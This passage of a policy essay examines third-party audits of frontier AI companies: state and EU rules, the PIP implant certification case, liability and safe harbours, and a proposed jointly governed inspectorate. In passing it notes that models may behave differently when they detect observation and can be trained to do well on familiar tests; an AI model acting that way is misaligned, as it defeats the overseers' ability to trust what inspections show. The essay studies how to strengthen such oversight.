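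Other states have sued OpenAI over different harms. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, mostly concerns ChatGPT's effects on users. It names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### The audit requirement in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

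The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly rules out an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but it may not rule out one whose donors own shares, or one whose parent company does other business with the developer. The act also sets no cooling-off period and no limit on how long a developer can keep the same auditor.

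The auditor has a right to see, without redactions, all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. To protect its secrets, the developer can make her read the materials on its premises and restrict her notes. Her report must explain what she examined, assess the developer's internal controls, describe any serious departures from the act, and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe each redaction as far as it safely can. The state's copies can have redactions too, so officials may be no better able than the public to judge whether the developer hid too much.

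The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework, followed it, and met the act's other publication duties. She doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough, so a developer with modest safeguards could pass, as a company could under Responsible Care.

A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the state attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the act covers, and far less than the $60 million that a month's delay cost the AI company in the earlier example. The penalty alone would therefore rarely persuade a company to delay a model. The act has no penalty for a careless auditor.

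The act protects employees who handle safety risks if they report a serious danger to state or federal officials or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. An engineer with the same fears as OpenAI's dismissed researchers would therefore be more clearly protected if she went to the attorney general than if she went to the auditor.

### California's rules for auditors

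California has regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on standards.

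A recognised organisation may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the organisation is free from the company's control and doesn't depend on it for operations or management. The agency can suspend or end the recognition, for example because of a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report. Each organisation reports every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require it to publish its audits.

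The second bill creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. An auditor can't take an assignment if she has a financial or business tie that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence.

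The legislature weakened one of these safeguards. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)), so an auditor can apply to a company soon after giving it a favourable report.

Virginia may follow with a licensing system for AI auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has directed a state commission to recommend one. Its publisher, Transparency Coalition, worked on several of these measures.

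### Europe's code and the federal bill

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to help show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, companies must test a model themselves and also have qualified outside evaluators test it. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a loophole, but evaluators are scarce. The company picks the evaluator, who must not depend on it financially or be under its control. The company sends a report on the model to the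 EU's AI Office and publishes a summary if this is needed to manage the risks.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest single penalty in Illinois. The fine is for breaking the AI Act, so a company that signs the code and ignores it mainly loses its easiest way to show compliance.

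In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would set uniform national rules for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, replacing what its sponsors call a patchwork of state regulations (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

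The bill would require auditors to judge whether a company's safety measures are strong enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which is more than Illinois requires of them. OpenAI supports this requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, explains that the government would license competing auditors and could revoke an auditor's licence for poor work. Even Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

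| Rule | Who picks and pays | Independence rules | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | No financial interest either way; no pay tied to results | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the developer |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | No control by the developer; no pay tied to results | The auditor's methods and changes in funding | Loss of state recognition for the auditor |
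| California AB 1405 | Not specified in the official summary | No ties likely to impair judgement; no job-seeking during the audit | The auditor's registration details | Removal from the registry; referral to the attorney general |
| EU code of practice | The developer picks; payment not specified | No financial dependence on the developer or control by it | A summary, where needed to manage risks | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million for the developer, under the AI Act |
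| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unclear | A government licence; other rules unclear | Developers' reports on their models; audit results unclear | Loss of licence for the auditor; unclear for the developer |

Illinois and California both ban tying an auditor's pay to the result, but they otherwise let companies pay their own auditors. An auditor there could therefore still lose a client by reporting faults, as in Gujarat.

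### The firm that certified PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later went to prison for fraud.

European law required PIP to have its quality system certified by a notified body, a private firm that a government has authorised to do this work. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, which had to review the implant's design file, approve PIP's quality system and visit periodically. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of the industrial silicone beforehand. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine the company's business records.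 Its later audit at Rana Plaza also drew complaints.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the inspector had been required to do.

In February 2017 the EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But if it had evidence that a product might not meet the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The court also held that these inspections exist to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. The German court dismissed Schmitt's case that June because it found no such evidence. In 2020 the German court ruled in another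 PIP case that a notified body that neglects its duties can be liable to patients, and sent that case back to a lower court.

French courts were less favourable to TÜV Rheinland. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court set aside that reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company has maintained that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it too. The deception is well established, but part of an inspector's job is to catch firms that lie.

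Under the EU court's rule, an inspector had to investigate further only if she saw a warning sign. Perversely, an inspector who never opened the purchase records was less likely to see one and so less likely to have that duty. The EU has since changed the law with a 2017 regulation that requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of its products.

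### Does liability make inspectors more careful?

In the earlier model, lawsuits would raise *D*, the cost to an inspector caught hiding a fault, because she might owe damages to victims. They would also raise *q*, her chance of being caught, because the victims' lawyers could demand her emails and working papers. An inspector who could be sued has a reason to read purchase records she would otherwise skip to save a day's work.

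This reason weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the inspector can pay. Under the Illinois act, property damage counts as catastrophic above $1 billion, about fourteen times the $71 million METR raised in 2026. Insurance could cover more, and an insurer that charged careless auditors higher premiums would give them a reason to improve. But insurers have no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate those premiums. They might refuse to cover such losses at all, and good evaluators might then leave the field.

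Liability can also lead inspectors to promise less. The inspectors of Rana Plaza and its suppliers escaped responsibility because their audits did not cover structural safety. An AI auditor worried about lawsuits would rather confirm that a company followed its framework than state that its model is safe. The Illinois audit checks whether the company followed its framework, while the FRONTIER Act would require the riskier judgement about safety.

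The evidence doesn't show how large either effect is. The PIP rulings came years after the inspections, so they can't show how TÜV Rheinland would have behaved if it had expected to be liable. Fear of lawsuits may not explain the narrow audits at Rana Plaza, since Loblaw itself chose to leave the building's structure out of them.

Liability would probably do more good if the law also set a minimum scope for audits. If the law required every AI auditor to examine monitoring logs from dates she chose herself, a lawyer couldn't remove that duty from the contract. A court could then ask whether she examined the logs, which is easier to judge than whether she should have suspected a problem.

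### Safe harbours

The first version of SB 813 offered AI developers a safe harbour, which is protection from legal liability for those who meet certain conditions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a developer would have had civil immunity for harms caused by a model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified it.

Protecting certified companies from lawsuits could persuade companies to accept inspection voluntarily, but it would also give them a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier. If a company faces a 1% chance of a $1 billion judgment, a certificate that blocks the lawsuit is worth $10 million to it. If the certifier makes a mistake, injured people lose their claim against the company and may have none against the certifier.

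The legislature removed the immunity. Under the final law, an audit that met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can use a good audit to show that it acted responsibly, and an injured person can still argue that the audit missed something. A thorough audit should therefore help more in court than a superficial one, so developers have some reason to hire a demanding auditor.

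Evaluators need protection too, since a company could sue them over a critical report. Signatories of the EU code agree not to take legal action or retaliate against certain outside evaluators who study their released models, provided the evaluators act responsibly. Evaluators must not, for example, misuse private data or threaten the company with their findings. The company can delay publication to fix a weakness, normally by no more than 30 business days. The code's protection from retaliation is close to what the AI Evaluator Forum asked for.

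A law can protect evaluators from the companies they criticise without also shielding them from the people their mistakes harm. It could excuse an honest misjudgement about whether a model is dangerous, since experts often disagree about that, but still hold evaluators liable for reporting tests they never ran or concealing faults they found.

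## How could AI companies be inspected under joint governance?

Under joint governance, a board on which AI companies share power with other parties would choose who inspects the companies. Laws that protect evaluators or punish careless ones mostly leave that choice to the companies themselves. No AI company appears to have accepted joint governance for its safety promises. Several proposals from 2026 include parts of this arrangement, and the experience of other industries suggests how to design the rest.

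### The bodies already proposed

The current talks grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants the United States to set up a standards body that tests the most capable models before release. He would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers and is funded by their fees. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA.

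Under Demis Hassabis's plan, companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Industry would provide most of the funding. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis describes a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Companies, government and open-source developers would also have seats, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The AI companies could not win a vote alone. But Hassabis doesn't explain who would choose the independent members, and whoever chose them would hold much of the power.

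By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without the government, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that a draft White House order didn't win enough support inside the administration.

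According to 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Its working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The group was discussing leadership candidates, including METR's Beth Barnes as a possible scientific adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on the list.

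SAFA would therefore give three AI companies a large say over who may audit them. Barnes would face a conflict of interest if she accepted, since METR would presumably want SAFA's certificate. FINRA gets most of its power from a legal duty to join and a public regulator above it, and SAFA would have neither. The signatories of the White House Accord must also hire their auditors by 31 December, probably before SAFA has certified any.

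The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would not by itself stop an AI company from choosing the mildest accredited firm.

By July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they disagreed about who should have the authority, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with the legal power to block unsafe models.

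| Proposal | Who would control it | Government's part | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A board with an independent majority | Oversight | None at first; later it could keep a model off the US market |
| SAFA | Apparently the three founding companies; membership is undecided | None | Not announced |
| Auditor of auditors | A non-profit body | Final approval of its standards | Indirect, through the accreditation of auditors |
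| Amodei's federal agency | The government | Full control | Could block unsafe models |

Unlike the Bangladesh Accord, none of these plans gives votes to organised representatives of the people at risk. The design below tries to do so. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

### Who could sit opposite the companies?

The unions in Bangladesh were effective opponents because their members worked in the dangerous buildings and they could take a brand to arbitration. An AI accident could harm people who have no connection with the company or with one another, so no single organisation represents them. Several groups could share the role:

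- Employees of AI companies know the most about the risks and are the nearest equivalent to the garment workers. But many own shares that would lose value after a bad report.
- Trade unions from other industries have lawyers, money and long experience of bargaining. Their members may worry more about losing their jobs to AI than about agents that escape from tests.
- Consumer and digital-rights groups are used to defending the general public. Some take donations from technology companies.
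- Organisations that run hospitals, banks or power grids are likely victims of a break-in by AI agents. They are also customers, and may want cheap new models as soon as possible.
- Independent scientists, whom Hassabis favours, are best placed to judge technical evidence. But they answer to nobody, and many have worked for AI companies or might like to.

A board could have nine votes, with four for AI developers, four for the other parties, and one for a chair. Smaller and open-source developers would fill one of the four company seats, so that the largest companies don't write the rules alone. The other parties' four seats would go to a member elected by AI companies' staff in a secret ballot and one member each from a union federation, consumer or digital-rights groups, and operators of essential services. Each group would choose its own member. Scientists would draft the technical standard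 but have no vote, and the government would send an observer.

The four developers would need a fifth vote to win, and the operators of essential services might often supply it, much as factory owners and brands can now outvote the unions in Bangladesh. Any decision to weaken the standard or cut the inspection budget should therefore need at least two votes from the seats opposite the companies. Both sides would have to agree on the chair. If they failed to agree within 60 days, an outside institution such as the National Academy of Sciences would appoint one.

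The board would hire a chief inspector for a single five-year term and could dismiss her only for proven misconduct or incompetence. The board would have no vote on her findings.

### What would the inspectors check?

The quickest option is to hold each company to its own promises. SAFA's main role would be to set practical benchmarks for those promises, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). But a company that promises little can pass easily, as companies could under Responsible Care.

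A common standard would close that gap but take longer to agree on. In Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, House Speaker Mike Johnson says there is "no consensus among them" about what the standards should be.

An inspectorate could start by checking companies against their existing promises, rewritten as testable claims, while the scientists draft a short set of minimum standards for all companies. If the board didn't accept, amend or reject a draft within 90 days, the draft would apply for one year. Without this rule, a company could keep a weak standard in force by prolonging the debate.

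The inspectors would also need tests that developers have never seen, because a developer can train a model to do well on familiar ones. Hassabis wants his standards body to develop such tests once it has the technical staff.

### Assigning the inspectors

Assigning inspectors at random stops a company from looking for a lenient one, and it was one of several changes that together made Gujarat's pollution audits more honest. But pollution auditors are mostly interchangeable, whereas an AI inspection team that understands biological weapons may know little about network security. The board could match skills to problems by choosing a team for each job, but every appointment would then become a negotiation, and companies would push for the team they found easiest.

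The two methods can be combined. The board would approve a list of qualified teams for each subject, and a lottery would pick one from the list. If one of three listed teams had a conflict of interest, the lottery would choose between the other two. If only one team qualifies, a lottery makes no difference until the inspectorate has trained another. The chosen team would stay with the company for two or three years. The company could object only on specific grounds, such as an inspector owning shares in a rival, and the chief inspector would rule on the objection.

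Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies test one another's models, including those of "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals have the skills and would look hard for faults, but they would also gain from raising a false alarm or stealing a secret. American nuclear utilities mostly lacked that incentive because they served separate territories. It would be safer to let company staff help design the tests but keep them out of rivals' offices.

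A common fund would pay each team a flat fee high enough to cover a thorough inspection. Auditors in Gujarat also earned more for accuracy, but that works best for measurements that anyone can repeat. If inspectors earned a bonus when their judgement of a safeguard matched a second team's, they would have a reason to guess what the other team would write.

### Where could the money come from?

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
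|---|---|---|
| Fees for each inspection | Companies can start paying at once | The company can stop hiring an inspector who reports faults |
| Philanthropy | It already supports METR, and the inspector needs no fee from the company | Donors may own shares in AI companies or lose interest |
| Insurers | They lose money when an inspector misses a fault | They have little data on AI losses and may refuse to cover them |
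| Government | It can require inspection and answers to voters | Its budget and priorities can change after an election |
| Industry levy | Payment doesn't depend on the findings | In a voluntary scheme, a company can leave and stop paying |

Insurers have a reason to pay for inspections only if they cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule on insurers' requests to exclude these risks from their policies, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

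A levy is probably the best main source for a jointly governed scheme. Suppose the member companies together earn $100 billion a year from AI, a round figure assumed for the example, and each pays 0.05% of its AI revenue. The inspectorate would receive

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million a year

A company with $40 billion in AI revenue would pay $20 million, and one with $2 billion would pay $1 million.

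METR raised $71 million in six months of 2026. The levy would bring in about 70% of that every year, and the inspectorate would not have to persuade donors to give again. If each employee cost $400,000 a year including overheads, 80 employees would cost $32 million, leaving $18 million for computing, secure offices and re-inspections. By comparison, METR's website lists 25 technical staff. An inspectorate as large as INPO, which has about 300 people, would cost $120 million at the same rate, or 0.12% of revenue.

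These sums are small for the companies. The total of $50 million is less than the $60 million that a month's delay cost one company in the earlier example. Agreeing on what counts as AI revenue would be harder. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and nobody can say exactly how much of that depends on AI. A levy on the computing power used for training would avoid this problem and also apply to companies that build dangerous models but sell little. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use, but the inspectors would need that figure anyway.

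If the company with $40 billion in revenue left, the inspectorate would lose 40% of its income. Members should therefore owe the levy for two years after they give notice, and the inspectorate should build up a reserve.

### Access and re-inspection

METR's access at Anthropic is a reasonable minimum for inspectors, but they should also be able to talk to any employee in private and should publish a list of what the company refused to show them. The right of access would belong to the inspectorate rather than to one team, so a company that disliked a report couldn't shut out the team that wrote it without publicly leaving the whole scheme.

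Models may behave differently during a test, so inspectors also need records of ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor must sample a model's behavior when it can't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objected that random samples don't let people anticipate new problems. Inspectors could reasonably use records to learn what a model already does and difficult tests to explore what it might do next.

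A second team would re-inspect a random 20% of the findings, the same rate as in Gujarat. If an inspector wrongly passes *k* claims in a year, the chance that the second team examines at least one of them is about 1 − 0.8^*k*, or 49% for three false passes and 67% for five.

When a finding depends on judgement, the second team would receive the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion. One disagreement would prove little, but a team that was usually more lenient than the others would stand out. Philanthropies could pay for this work so that the two checks have different funders. Brundage and colleagues already want philanthropists, insurers and others to fund studies of audit quality.

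### Who decides what to redact?

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he reserved Anthropic's right to redact sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that begins this way has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too harsh, because a report could contain instructions for an attack. But someone other than the company should decide whether a passage is too dangerous to publish.

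Law professor Lilian Edwards predicts that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The referee should therefore be a small panel, perhaps a retired judge and two technical experts, paid from the common fund.

The inspectorate would publish every report within 30 working days of finishing the draft. Before then, the company could ask the panel to remove specific passages on grounds such as security, customers' privacy or trade secrets. The panel would decide within ten working days. Each redaction would expire after six months unless the company showed that publication would still cause harm, since many technical secrets lose their value as rivals catch up. The published report would mark each redaction, and the panel would state whether the missing evidence made the company look better or worse.

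### When a company fails

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants companies to have a duty to fix the faults that testers find.

Under a jointly governed scheme, that duty would come from a contract between the companies and the organisations that govern the scheme with them. A company that failed an inspection would agree to a corrective action plan with dates. If it missed a date, the inspectorate would issue a public warning. Any member of the board could then take the company to arbitration. The arbitrator could order the company to fix the problem or to hold back a model until it had done so, and a court could enforce the order.

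Fines would work less well. If each day of delay costs a company $2 million and the fine is $1 million a day, releasing the model with the fault is cheaper than delaying it. The contract could set a higher figure, but American courts often refuse to enforce agreed damages that are meant to punish rather than compensate.

In Bangladesh, factories that refused repairs could lose their customers. Governments are among the largest customers of AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that they require audits of the AI they buy, especially for defence and health. A public agency could likewise refuse to buy new models from a company that ignored an arbitrator's order.

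### One promise from complaint to repair

Take the earlier example of a company that promises to flag every unapproved connection from a training environment and to respond within an hour. An inspection could go like this:

1. **Day 1.** An engineer tells the inspectorate in confidence that nobody answers the alerts at weekends, because the company has moved the weekend staff to a product launch.
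2. **Days 2 to 22.** The inspectors trigger 60 harmless forbidden connections, 20 of them at weekends. They already run unannounced drills at every member company, so the extra ones don't reveal that anyone has complained. The software flags all 60. Staff respond within an hour to 39 of the 40 weekday alerts but to only 6 of the 20 weekend ones.
3. **Days 23 to 25.** The inspectors read three months of alert logs and staff rotas. They interview eight people in private, enough to hide who spoke first. The logs show that the weekend failures began ten weeks earlier.
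4. **Day 26.** The company receives a draft. The promise about the software holds for the kinds of connection that the inspectors tried, with a miss rate below about 5%. The promise about the response is false. The company immediately disconnects the training environment from the internet at weekends, so that the report won't tell attackers about an open gap.
5. **Days 27 to 33.** The company may correct errors of fact. It shows that a wrong clock made one weekday response look late, and the inspectors change 39 to 40.
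6. **Days 34 to 47.** The company asks the panel to redact the approved addresses, the name of an unreleased model and the weekend figures. The panel agrees to hide the addresses for six months and the name until the model's release, if that comes sooner. It refuses to hide the weekend figures, which are only embarrassing.
7. **Day 48.** The inspectorate publishes the report and a corrective action plan. The company has 14 days to staff the weekends again.
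8. **Days 62 to 104.** The company reconnects the environment, and a second team, chosen by lot, triggers 30 weekend alerts. Staff answer every one in time, which rules out a failure rate above about 10%. The inspectorate records the repair and notes that the finding will lapse if the company replaces its monitoring software or changes its rota.

If the company had refused to staff the weekends, the arbitrator would have had a fairly simple question to decide, because the promise included a time limit. A promise to respond "promptly" would have led to a long argument about whether six hours was prompt.

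### Secrets and antitrust

An inspectorate that holds the secrets of several AI companies would be an obvious target for spies, so it should hold as few as possible. Inspectors would read sensitive files on the company's premises and leave them there. The inspectorate would keep only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. A second team could then use the fingerprint to confirm that it was reading the same evidence. Board members from rival companies would see nothing before publication. These steps would reduce the risk of a leak but not eliminate it, because inspectors could still remember what they had read.

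Agreements between competitors can also raise antitrust problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. American antitrust law usually allows competitors to set common safety standards through an open process, but agreements on output or release dates are much more likely to violate it. Hassabis's proposal would let the standards body coordinate a slowdown, which carries more antitrust risk than inspection alone.

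A joint inspectorate could lower the legal risk by judging each company separately against a published standard and never discussing release dates with several companies at once. The founders could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. Giving outsiders votes helps address Gomez's complaint that the largest companies write the rules, but the scheme could still face a lawsuit.

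### Too few inspectors, and models that change quickly

There are too few qualified inspectors to give every company a full team. A shared inspectorate would at least use them more efficiently, because a team that has designed a good monitoring drill for one company can reuse most of it at the next. Much of the work also doesn't need an AI researcher. In the example above, an accountant could have checked the rotas. Desai points out that technical evaluators know how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence.

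The inspectorate should still begin with a few important promises at each company. If it tried to cover everything in its first year, its checks would probably be shallow, like those paid for under Gujarat's old system.

Models also change faster than inspectors can report on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic inspections of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, along with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. Commercial auditors have also started to retest more often. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes a technical test every quarter.

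Checks on promises about conduct also stay valid longer than measurements of a model. Inspectors learn little about a new model from a test of how well its predecessor wrote malicious code, but a finding about whether staff answer alarms at weekends can hold through several models.

### Companies that stay out or leave

Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside SAFA's first round of assessments. In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed a declaration agreeing to some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit reported on the declaration in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

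Chinese developers have even less reason to join an American-led scheme. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that the only incentive Hassabis offers foreign companies is access to the US market, and a voluntary body can't close that market to anyone.

Membership in a joint inspectorate could still be worth having if large customers and insurers asked for it. The utilities' insurer, for example, required them to belong to INPO. Members could also promise to stay for five years, as the brands did in Bangladesh, and to let inspectors finish any open case after they leave. But if a careless company stays out and gains customers by releasing models sooner, members will be tempted to follow it, and a voluntary contract can't fully solve that problem.

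David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan for compulsory audits "regulatory capture" because the rules impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb and start-ups can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A levy based on revenue partly answers this objection, since small companies pay little for the inspection itself, but they would still have to keep logs and staff a rota. Hassabis would exempt models below a capability threshold, which seems sensible, though a small company's model can still be dangerous if users can download it and remove its safeguards.

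### Could the companies capture the board?

The companies will always have more money and better information than the other parties on the board. They could hire a promising board member, fund the group that nominated her, or overwhelm her with technical papers. Organisations with seats on the board should have to refuse donations from AI companies, and the board members they nominate should wait two years after leaving before working for one. The common fund should pay for these members' advisers.

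These rules would slow capture but probably not prevent it. The council in Bangladesh grew more lenient through small changes, such as longer grace periods. The inspectorate could make a similar drift visible by publishing the board's votes, every deadline extension, and the number of warnings each year. Because the board can't edit findings, the inspectors would still publish faults that a captured board had decided to ignore.

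### Why not a public regulator?

Many people think only a government can inspect AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in September in favor of replacing corporate self-regulation with government oversight. Amodei now agrees that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and wants Congress to consider giving the government the power to block training runs and releases.

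They are right that a regulator would cover more companies, since it can inspect those that never volunteered. It can also demand documents and impose penalties. A regulator answers to elected politicians, whereas the board of a joint inspectorate would have power over an important industry without anyone having voted for it. Factory owners in Bangladesh made a similar complaint about foreign brands and unions.

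But Congress hasn't created such a regulator, and the existing federal body may be too small. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models. People involved in the SAFA talks doubt that it has the staff and money to examine the most capable models, although their employers may prefer a body they control. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law would strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint would also override state laws, so it could remove existing duties before a stronger CAISI was ready.

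A public regulator can also be too close to the industry, as the FAA was to Boeing, or lose its independence when the government changes. A joint inspectorate would provide a second check, as INPO does alongside the NRC. But it would do more harm than good if politicians used it as a reason to delay legislation. According to 李, a participant in the work of the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation.

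The founding contract could reduce this danger. It could run for only five years, give CAISI the right to re-inspect any finding, and require the inspectorate to hand its standards and records to a public regulator as soon as one has the power to use them.
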